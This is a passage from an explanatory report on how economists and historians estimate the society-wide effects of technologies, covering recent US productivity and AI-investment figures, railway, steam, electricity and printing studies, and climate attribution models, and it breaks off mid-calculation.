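With σ at 1.7, the middle column becomes about 91, 23, 10 and 3 years. "Never" means that no amount of waiting is enough, because new data do not reduce the uncertainty about the 12 baseline years. With that baseline, the method cannot reliably detect any rise smaller than about 1.2 points. A longer baseline would help, but it would include decades when the trend was different.

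An important effect could go undetected. If AI added one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, an hour's work would produce about 10% more, but a researcher with a 12-year baseline would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change by the end of the decade. An extra 3 points a year would show within a few years. The absence of a clear break is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but almost none against a modest one.

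The recent American figures fit this description. If the CSIS averages cover six years before the change and three after it, the rise of 1.1 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to +3.2 points. The data are compatible with both no change and one of the fastest accelerations on record.

Economists can get an answer sooner by making stronger assumptions. Kahn and Rich's model assumes that productivity has only two possible trend growth rates, 1.3% and 2.9% a year, and estimates the probability of each. It also uses data on consumption and hourly pay, which should follow the same trend as productivity over the long run. With the data available at the time, it would have detected the late-1990s acceleration in productivity within two years.

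Revisions to the data can mislead such a model. From mid-2005 it signaled a return to slow growth because pay appeared sluggish. Statisticians then revised pay upward, and by November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the fast trend was intact. But the Cleveland Fed (2025), using a model of the same type, now dates a change of trend to 2005, so the model's earlier signal was apparently right. Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that people change their minds about the productivity trend mostly because of growth in later years, and less because of corrections to old figures.

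### What explains the recent rise in productivity?

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also reports that productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019. Output grew at a rate of 3.7% in the quarter and hours by only 0.1%, so nearly all of the output growth counted as productivity growth.

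An earlier revision shows how much estimates of productivity growth depend on the count of hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, but left output unchanged. Together with a strong fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth for the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Suppose a firm kept 100 workers through the pandemic when it needed only 90. Once it stops replacing people who leave and falls to 90, its output per worker rises by 11% with no new technology. Another firm needed all 100 until AI allowed 90 to do the same work. The two firms would have the same output and the same number of workers throughout, so statistics on output and hours cannot show which firm's gain came from AI.

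CSIS believes the first story explains most of the national rise. Annual growth in hours was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed, whereas during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000 output growth rose to about 5% a year. CSIS also found that hours growth slowed most after 2021 in the industries that had kept the most workers until then. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

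That comparison is the best evidence for the sceptical reading, because it tests for a pattern that AI and labour hoarding would not both produce. But the industry figures stop in 2024, when AI tools were much weaker, and a comparison between industries misses any effect common to all of them (the missing intercept). CSIS accepts that AI may be affecting firms in ways these data cannot yet show.

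Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco are more hopeful. Their *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares labour productivity with total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses equipment and labour together. Giving a worker a better computer raises labour productivity, but it raises total factor productivity only if output grows by more than the extra equipment explains. With data to the end of 2025, a two-trend model gives a 57% probability of fast growth based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity.

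A similar gap opened between the two measures in the mid-1990s. When the researchers ran their model on data only up to 1997, it did not clearly show the boom already under way. Today's data therefore resemble the early stage of a boom, but they would look much the same if the rise were temporary. CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from total factor productivity, which grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. CSIS also sees a difference from the 1990s, when hours were rising and output led the acceleration.

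Soto and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI caused a large part of the national rise in productivity. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the gap in growth rates between more and less exposed industries has stayed fairly steady over time. If AI were responsible for much of the rise, that gap should have widened. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Nightly, adds that output growth and employment growth have differed by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

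The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the forecasts behind the federal budget, has nonetheless begun to assume that AI will raise output per worker. CSIS calculates that if the part of the productivity acceleration due to slower growth in hours reversed, the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

### How much of growth comes from building AI?

Productivity concerns the effects of using AI, but building data centres also adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Economists have disagreed widely about how much. The economist Jason Furman calculated that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% a year without the technology categories (Fortune, 2025). Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, quoted by Futurism, thought that AI investment had contributed much less in 2025 than people commonly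 believed.

Much of the disagreement concerns imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $70 million and GDP rises by $30 million. Counting only the investment makes AI's contribution look more than three times its actual size.

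| Estimate | Period | What it counts | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, cited by Knightley | First half of 2025 | Technology and software investment | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | January to September 2025 | AI-related business spending | About 39% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | Software, data centres, power and computers | 0.75 points before imports, 0.14 after |
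| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | 0.73 of 2.1 points after imports |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Three definitions | 50%, 44% or 36% of growth |

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the quarterly figures from Soto and colleagues. Rubinton and Patro (2026) made their estimate in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Rubinton told ColoradoBiz that she stands by it. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, used one set of data to show how much definitions matter. AI's share of US economic growth is 50% when counting all information-processing equipment, 44% when counting only computers, software and data centres, and 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips.

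US growth figures for the third quarter of 2026 have not settled whether national statistics can show AI's effect. The government's first estimate of growth was 3.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), and its second, four weeks later, was 4.3%. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that spending on computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of AI-related hardware subtracted. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points. This subtraction only cancels spending that statisticians have already added under investment, so the Kommersant report is wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding growth back.

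None of these shares shows what would have happened without AI. Without the AI boom, some of the builders, electricity and finance would have gone to other projects. Knightley notes that other business investment fell for six quarters in a row while technology spending surged, and thinks the surge displaced it. If so, AI's true contribution was smaller than its share in the accounts. But rising technology stocks have also made wealthy households richer. Knightley estimates that their extra spending amounts to about 0.44% of GDP, generously assuming that AI caused the whole rise in household financial wealth since late 2022.

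### What do national statistics leave out?

Second Thoughts describes a New York Times reporter who saved $36,000 in fees by selling his house with help from Google's chatbot Gemini instead of an estate agent. The house still sold, but he paid no agent's fee, which would have counted towards GDP. The seller is better off, but measured GDP falls unless he spends the savings on something else the country produces.

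Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list several ways in which official figures can understate AI's benefits. Free services have no price, so national accounts record no household spending on them. In May 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan, so more than 95% of users were not on that plan. Many firms also get AI as part of software they already buy, and official surveys don't separate AI purchases from other software.

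National statistics can also miss improvements in quality. To calculate real output, statisticians divide what customers pay by a price index. Suppose firms pay a legal service $1 million a year both before and after AI makes its advice twice as useful. If statisticians adjusted the price index for the improvement, it would fall by half and real output would double. Without that adjustment, measured real output would not change.

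Even if prices were measured perfectly, national statistics might not show how AI changes production. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to steam power. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Seeing that would have required counting factories and the textile workers who lived in towns.

These omissions distort a trend projection only if their size changes. If statisticians had always missed half a point of growth a year, the projection and the later figures would be too low by the same amount, and the gap between them would be correct. AI may be changing how much they miss, since free and fast-improving services now do work that people used to pay for.

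Other measures can exaggerate AI's effect by counting activity instead of output. In 2026 the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A company that measured output by lines of code would conclude that it had nearly tripled, although users may have gained little. Bottlenecks such as testing and deciding what to build can hold back the finished product.

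The national accounts, by contrast, may understate the value of the same code. Statisticians usually value what a firm makes for its own use at its production cost. If AI lets the same programmers build twice as much in-house software for the same pay, the software's recorded value stays the same.

### Words that arrived with ChatGPT

Trend projection works much better when the change is large, sudden and unlike anything another cause would produce. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues published such a case in *Science Advances* in 2025. To find out how many scientists were using AI to write, they examined the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

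"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared the projection with the actual share. The word "delves" appeared about 28 times as often as projected. The pandemic had also changed scientists' vocabulary abruptly, but mostly by adding nouns for new subjects, such as "coronavirus". The words that exceeded their projections in 2024 were mainly verbs and adjectives that chatbots use often and that fit a paper on any subject. A new disease or discovery would not make cardiologists and dentists adopt the same general words in the same year, so the pattern supports attributing the change to chatbots as well as detecting it.

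The researchers then estimated the share of abstracts on which scientists had used AI. As an invented example, suppose the old trend implies that 10% of abstracts would contain at least one word from a certain list, but 23% do. Then at least 13% of abstracts contain such a word because of the change. The true share of abstracts edited with AI is probably higher, because this count misses those in which AI left none of the listed words. With their real list, Kobak and colleagues estimated that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

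This method measures how many scientists use AI, but not whether their papers became better or worse. The estimate would also be too high if some scientists began to imitate the style of chatbots without using them. The method will probably become less sensitive as authors learn to delete the telltale words and companies release models that write differently.

### Records from before 2022

Kobak and colleagues could draw their line only because a public database had stored abstracts from earlier years. Records from before ChatGPT are valuable because nobody can now collect a sample of writing from a world without chatbots. Physicists similarly sought out steel made before 1945 for sensitive instruments, because steel made after the first nuclear explosions contained traces of fallout. Robyn Speer, who maintained wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in many languages, stopped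 updating it in 2024 because AI-generated text had contaminated its sources.

Some baselines survive because someone stored the material for another purpose. Universities hold old essays, and Galdin and Silbert could measure how cover letters lost their value because Freelancer.com still had letters from 2021. Other baselines can't be recovered. Coyle and Poquiz recommend surveys that ask workers which tasks they do, how long each takes and which tools they use. A survey that starts now can track later changes, but asking workers to remember what they did in 2021 is a poor substitute for having asked them then.

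Forecasts can also serve as baselines, since forecasters record them before the outcome is known. Professional forecasters lowered their outlook for American productivity growth to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). They began to raise it only a year later. Growth has since run well above 1.3%, but forecasters also misjudge growth when no new technology is involved.

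Even with the best records, a trend projected from the two years before ChatGPT may be misleading, because those years included lockdowns, school closures and a hiring boom in technology. Leaving them out means going back to data from 2019. Researchers who want to measure the effects of the next generation of AI will face a similar choice, and their baseline will include records kept in 2026.

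## How were the effects of railways, steam and computers measured?

Economic historians have estimated the effects of steam engines on nineteenth-century Britain and of railways on the United States, though nobody can observe either country without these technologies. Their work is the strongest evidence against the claim that society-wide effects cannot be known. They have argued longest about the American railways. Published estimates of what the country would have lost in 1890 without them include 2.7%, 3.2%, 5.5% and 26.7%. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about how Americans would have lived without trains.

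### Pricing the canals

The economic historian Robert Fogel began the argument in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Without railways, farmers and merchants would have sent their goods by river, canal and wagon. Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 that way, and subtracted what it cost by rail. Economists call the difference the social saving:

social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with them) × tons shipped.

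Suppose that railways carry 100 million tons at $1 a ton and that the alternatives would cost $1.50. The social saving is $50 million. Fogel considered such a figure an upper limit, because people ship less when shipping costs more. If they sent only 80 million tons at $1.50, they would pay $40 million extra. Shipping each of the other 20 million tons is worth between $1 and $1.50 to its shipper, so losing those shipments would cost at most another $10 million, and probably about half that.

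Fogel's full calculation also included the lost value of farmland that he assumed people would have abandoned without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) point out in *Growth Off the Rails* that this loss makes up much of his total of 2.7% of GDP.

The method needs only costs and quantities for the next-best means of transport, not an untreated country. But it assumes that the railways' only benefit was lower transport costs. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, objected in 1969 that this ignores increasing returns to scale. If large factories produce more cheaply than small ones, and expensive transport keeps factories small, losing the railways would also raise manufacturing costs.

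### Following the effects from county to county

Another approach compares counties that railways reached with counties they did not, but it has the same spillover problem as regional comparisons of AI. A new line in Iowa lets Iowan farmers sell in Chicago, and Ohio farmers who used to supply Chicago may then get less for their wheat.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its main title with Fogel's book, dealt with this by changing what they measured. Trade theory implies that the whole railway network, near and far, affects a county through a single quantity called its market access. Roughly,

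market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ τ^θ),

where τ is the cost of trading with the other county (1 if transport is free, 1.5 if it adds half to the price) and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. With θ at 8, a distant city of a million people counts for about 39,000 when τ is 1.5. If a railway cuts τ to 1.2, the same city counts for about 233,000. A county's market access can therefore improve because of a line hundreds of miles away.

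Railway companies may have built where they expected growth, which would make railways look more useful than they were. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, who apply the same measure to factories, control for each county's own railway building, so their estimates rely on changes elsewhere in the network. They also use the fact that counties with good access to navigable water had less to gain from railways. Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* checks for this bias in India using more than 40,000 km of lines that planners approved but nobody built. It finds no spurious effects from them.

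Researchers can then recalculate every county's market access without the railways and work out the consequences. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. That loss of wealth corresponds to a yearly income loss of 3.2% of GNP, close to Fogel's figure.

Land values can measure the whole gain from railways only under the assumption that, without railways, Americans would leave or immigrants would never arrive until those who remained were as well off as they were with them. This would take a population about 58% smaller. Since the workers who stay neither gain nor lose from railways, the benefit goes into the price of land, which cannot move.

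### Why the largest estimate is ten times Fogel's

Hornbeck and Rotemberg extend the same model and find a similar yearly loss for land, 3.5% of GNP. Their larger figures come from a loss that the earlier studies assumed to be zero. In the census returns for 1860 to 1880, manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they charged high markups or could not borrow enough to expand. If so, a workshop that buys another $80 of inputs and turns them into $100 of goods adds $20 to national income beyond what the inputs cost.

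Railways encouraged such expansion in many counties at once. In counties where market access rose by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880, productivity rose by 20% more. Productivity here is the value of output minus the cost of inputs. Counties achieved this gain mostly by using more inputs, with little improvement in how well they used them.

These comparisons between counties miss the railways' effect on the size of the whole American economy. To estimate that effect, Hornbeck and Rotemberg have to assume how many people would have lived in the United States without railways, and they try several figures.

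| Estimate | The United States of 1890 without railways | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | The same freight goes by water and wagon, and farmers abandon some land | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | People leave until those who stay are as well off as before, and land loses value | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is the same, but workers are 33% worse off | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is 33% smaller, and workers are 22% worse off | 14% |
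| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is 66% smaller, and workers are as well off as before | 26.7% |

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's losses are in addition to the extra cost of transport. Adding Fogel's 2.7% to their 5.5% gives 8.2%, about three times Fogel's estimate, even if nobody leaves the country.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's largest estimate of the loss has a 99% confidence interval of 24.7% to 26.9%. This narrow interval covers only uncertainty in the measured gap between sales and costs. Holding the population fixed lowers the estimate to 5.5%. Assuming that firms outside manufacturing had no such gap lowers it to 16.5%, and assuming that no firms had one lowers it to zero. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth about population lies somewhere between their two extremes. Their estimates are also for the United States alone. The loss to the world would have been smaller, because people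 who never emigrated would have worked somewhere else.

The same model can estimate the effects of delay. If Americans had stopped building railways in 1870, productivity in 1890 would have been 9.9% lower, and if they had stopped in 1880, 2.6% lower. Doubling freight rates would have lowered productivity by 8.7%. Digging the extra canals that Fogel thought feasible would have offset only 12% of the loss from having no railways at all.

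Sixty years of work on one technology in one country has produced a tenfold range of estimates. The range is still informative because all the published estimates are losses, and defending a particular figure requires defending a particular assumption about migration and markets. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that railway companies kept only about 7% of the social return on their investment, so the companies' profits would have been a very poor measure of the railways' value.

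### Steam's slow start

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, asked a different question about Britain: how much of its productivity growth came through steam? Crafts used growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. For steam engines the calculation has two parts:

contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + (yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP).

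Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying this saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds roughly another 0.05 points a year. This second calculation uses Fogel's social saving method, but compares newer steam engines with older ones instead of railways with canals.

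Crafts made a similar calculation for railways and added the two together.

| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sixty years later, steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. According to the published version of the study (2004), steam's effect peaked about a century after Watt, once engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure engines that did the same work as his with well under half the coal.

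Crafts warns that such figures do not measure how much faster Britain grew because of steam, since that depends on what investors would have built instead. Some mill owners would have put up more water wheels, which would make steam's true effect smaller than its contribution in the accounts. Steam may also have helped industries in ways the accounts miss, such as by letting factories cluster in towns after 1850, which would make its true effect larger. The shares of recent American growth credited to AI investment have the same limitation.

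### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity took about forty years to raise American growth substantially. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. The share passed 50% only in the 1920s, when factory productivity also surged. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used this history to explain why the computers of the 1970s and 1980s seemed to do so little for productivity.

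In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts from the shaft drove every machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft were often disappointed with the savings, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then place machines in the order materials moved through them, run some while others stood idle, and put up lighter buildings, which no longer had to support heavy shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) concludes that electricity mattered less for the energy it saved than for the extra output that factories got from the same workers and equipment.

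A social-saving calculation that priced only the energy would have missed most of the effect of electrification, because energy made up just 0.5% to 3% of factories' costs. Moving materials around the factory accounted for over 20% of the average wage bill. Growth-accounting studies credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing efficiency from 1919 to 1929.

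All of that rests on national totals. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied individual factories instead, using North Carolina's reports on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron compared each mill with itself over time, which removed any lasting differences between mills that electrified and mills that did not. Electrified mills produced more and became more productive. Electrified factories also paid higher average wages, though the best-paid workers gained most and workers' share of the output fell.

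Mills were slower to switch to electricity if they had already invested in water power or lacked the backing of a corporation. A nearby hydroelectric plant helped only if it was within about 30 km. Because of these obstacles, electrified and unelectrified mills operated side by side for two decades, which allowed Damron to compare them. As with the hundred firms, the gap between the two groups may include orders that electrified mills took from the others.

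### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's answer, restated in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* (2000), was that factories and offices need decades to reorganise around a technology of this kind. Part of the delay is arithmetic, because the yearly gain from a cost-saving technology depends on how many firms are switching to it, and it peaks only after about half have switched. David nonetheless advised caution about using the dynamo to predict the future of the computer, since a numerical resemblance between the two may be coincidence.

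*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) states the argument mathematically. It starts from the fact that firms must spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation before a new technology pays off, and that national accounts record little of what this spending creates.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. One year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around computers instead of making goods. Recorded output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is worth $1 million, but the statistics don't count it as output. The next year the ten return to their old jobs, and the new way of working adds $200,000, so recorded output rises to $10.2 million and measured productivity rises by 13%. The firm was no less efficient in the first year, and in the second it was only earning a return on the redesign. Plotted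 over time, the error follows a J-shaped curve, first falling below zero and then rising above it. Once firms invest in reorganisation at a steady pace, the understatement and the overstatement cancel.

The researchers use firms' stock market values to estimate the uncounted investment. If a firm spends $1 million on computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the extra $2 million to intangible assets such as training and new procedures. In a later draft of the paper, adding the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software raises the estimated level of American productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and by 15.9% at the end of 2017.

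This method depends on investors being right. A firm's value may also rise because it has few competitors or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count the increase as productive assets in either case. If it were applied to AI companies in 2026, it would count any stock-market bubble as invisible capital.

The J-curve is also hard to test early, because flat productivity is consistent both with a technology that firms are still learning to use and with one that does not work. With computers, productivity growth did rise later. In the estimates Crafts uses, output per hour outside farming grew by 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990 and by 2.43% a year between 1996 and 2001. The contribution from information technology rose from 0.68 to 1.79 percentage points. Even in the years Solow was complaining about, information technology accounted for half of the growth, and the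 puzzle was why the rest had slowed.

### Printing

The printing press is a useful case because national accounts did not exist when it arrived, and because few people think of its effects as mainly economic. Jeremiah Dittmar studied its effects through the growth of European cities in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Johannes Gutenberg developed movable type in Mainz around 1450. Few people knew how to cast the metal letters, and the craft spread as trained printers set up shops elsewhere.

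A city that acquired a printing press early might already have been thriving, so a plain comparison could confuse cause and effect. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz to help isolate the effect of the press. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses sooner, and the distance should otherwise have had little effect on their prospects. Cities with a press by 1500 had grown no faster than others before printing, but over the following century they grew about 60% faster than similar cities without one.

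As with the railways, this is a relative effect. Some of the people who moved to printing cities would otherwise have lived in other towns, so printing may have increased Europe's total urban population by much less. City size is also only an indirect measure of what people read or believed. Jared Rubin applied the same idea to religion in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

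### Which of these advantages does AI lack?

These studies revealed a good deal about effects on a whole society without an untreated world for comparison, which disproves the strongest version of the claim that such effects cannot be known. But they benefited from conditions that hold only partly for AI.

Railways, presses and electric motors spread slowly and unevenly, for reasons that often had little to do with the outcomes researchers wanted to measure. Researchers could use a mill 50 km from a hydroelectric plant to estimate fairly well how a mill 20 km from the plant would have fared without electricity. Chatbots became available almost everywhere with an internet connection at nearly the same time, and no geographical obstacle separated users from non-users as distance from Mainz did for the printing press. The remaining variation is in how much firms and workers use AI, which is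 largely their own choice. The history of electricity suggests that some useful variation may last, since firms that reorganise around AI could coexist for years with firms that do not.

Fogel could price the alternative to a railway because canals and wagons existed and would have carried much of the same freight. This method works only partly for AI. Suppose clients bought 50,000 pages of translation a year when people charged $20 a page, and now buy a million pages a year from AI at $1. The social saving is $19 a page, or $19 million. But clients did not buy 950,000 of those pages at $20, and may value them at barely more than $1 each, so the true gain could be anywhere from about $1 million to $19 million. When a teenager confides in a chatbot at night, the alternative is unclear and probably has no price.

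Historians also had time, though some questions remain unsettled after two centuries. In an influential account, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that workers' share of national income fell during Britain's industrial revolution, from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) found that it rose to about 60%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of price index. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought. Crafts adjusted them for the prices of everything Britain produced, using annual figures that other historians published only in 2015. People who cite the industrial revolution as a warning about AI and wages often rely on the older estimate.

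The records that survive also limit what hindsight can show. Damron had to use one state's reports because the original American factory returns no longer exist, and even these list the same manufacturer as "Jug Town" in 1915 and "W. M. Penland" in 1918. Researchers who study AI have better records, with monthly payroll data for millions of people, whereas Hornbeck and Rotemberg had a census every ten years. More frequent data can show a change sooner, but cannot shorten the wait for effects that take decades to develop. An economist who applied Crafts's method in 1830 would have found that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, and might reasonably have concluded that it hardly mattered.

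### What the estimates leave out

Even the largest railway estimate covers only the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model of America without railways changes where people live and how much factories produce, but it leaves out elections, wars and marriages. Neither the 2.7% nor the 26.7% includes the effects of carrying troops and supplies in the American Civil War, or of carrying settlers to land from which the government had driven Native Americans. Crafts's figures for steam include the cost of coal to its buyers, but not the damage that burning it did to other people's lungs and, much later, to the climate.

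Research on electricity has come closer to family life. According to studies Damron cites, electrification moved workers out of farming and drew more skilled women into paid jobs. These studies cover who worked and where, but include little about how parents raised children or whom people married.

Economists left out much of this because they were asking economic questions, and Rubin's work on the Reformation shows that similar methods can also measure non-economic effects. But Rubin compared cities with one another, and that kind of comparison would not show whether printing helped cause the religious wars that followed the Reformation, because the wars reached towns with and without a press.

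## Can a model stand in for the world that was never observed?

Fogel calculated how America would have fared without railways, and Heckman and colleagues simulated a country without a larger tuition subsidy. In both cases a model, a set of equations for how people or things respond to one another, supplied the missing counterfactual. Economists still argue about how far to trust such models. Climate scientists use models for the same purpose, but few scientists now dispute their main estimates of human influence on the climate.

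### Did people cause the heatwave of 2003?

In the summer of 2003 a heatwave contributed to tens of thousands of deaths in Europe. Very hot summers also happened before industry existed, so nobody can show that this one would not have occurred without emissions. Scientists can estimate how much likelier emissions made it. If P₁ is the probability of such a summer in the actual climate, and P₀ the probability in a climate without human influence, then

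fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P₀ / P₁.

For example, if emissions raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the fraction is 0.75.

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, estimated this fraction in four steps.

1. They defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature over much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean was more than 1.6°C above its 1961–1990 average. Since the start of the records in 1851, only 2003 had passed that mark.
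2. They simulated the climate with a computer model from the UK's Met Office, once with human influences such as greenhouse gases and once with only natural ones, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun.
3. They compared both simulations with measured temperatures, and found that natural influences alone could not explain the observed warming.
4. They used the model to estimate how often summers in the climate of the 1990s would pass the 1.6°C mark with the human influence and without it.

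The best estimate of the fraction was 0.75, so human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. Stott and colleagues were more than 90% confident that the risk had at least doubled. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of two to ten times.

Modest warming can multiply the risk of a record summer because such summers lie at the far end of the distribution. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve and the threshold for a record is 3 standard deviations above the natural average, about 0.135% of summers would pass it. If the average rises by only 0.45 standard deviations, that share quadruples to 0.54%.

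If natural summers varied 50% more than in this example, the same warming would only double the risk, from 2.3% to 4.5%. A model that underestimates natural variation will therefore overestimate human influence. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, points out that Stott and colleagues may instead have underestimated human influence, because they assumed that emissions raise the average temperature without making summers more variable. Other research suggests that changes in soil moisture and vegetation may increase both the average and the variability, which would add to the risk of extremes.

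### The ozone layer without a treaty

Climate models can also estimate what a policy prevented. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without that agreement, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year.

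In that simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The seasonal hole over the Antarctic becomes a year-round loss at both poles. Ozone low in the tropical stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation have more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes.

A researcher who extrapolated the trend in the tropical measurements from 2050 would have missed the collapse. The model includes it because the chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica every spring also operates in the tropics once the air there becomes cold enough.

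Newman and colleagues could use well-tested chemistry to calculate with some confidence what a given amount of chlorine does to ozone, but they had to guess how much chlorine people would have released. At 3% growth a year, production doubles about every 23 years. Even without a treaty, some governments might have banned CFCs and firms might have found cheaper substitutes, which would have delayed the damage.

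### Why climate models convince

Climate models rest on physical laws that scientists established separately from the single history the models are used to explain, for example by measuring in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. Modellers still have to approximate some processes, such as cloud formation, and they adjust those approximations to fit observations.

Scientists have also repeatedly tested climate models and competing explanations for the warming. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a climate model to forecast that the volcano's haze would cool the world by about half a degree, and it did. The article *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004) describes a test of one such explanation, that thermometers had recorded the heat of growing cities rather than global warming. Cities trap heat mostly on calm nights, so if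 this were true, calm nights should have warmed faster than windy ones. Between 1950 and 2000, night-time temperatures rose by about 0.19°C a decade on both.

Finally, dozens of research groups run climate models, and many have built their own. The models share some code and assumptions, so they are not fully independent, but an error in one group's program is unlikely to appear in all of them. Economic models of AI have much less of this support.

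### How a list of tasks becomes a growth forecast

Many economic models of AI are task-based. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email or checking an invoice, and specify which tasks AI will take over or speed up. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turns such a list into a growth figure with a version of a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten:

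rise in productivity = (share of the economy's tasks that AI affects) × (average cost saving on those tasks).

If checking invoices accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Productivity here means total factor productivity, not output per hour.

Acemoglu takes the inputs from other people's research on the United States. Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up about 19.9% of the economy, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. On these tasks AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for about 53.5% of the total cost of such work, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. The rise in productivity over ten years is therefore

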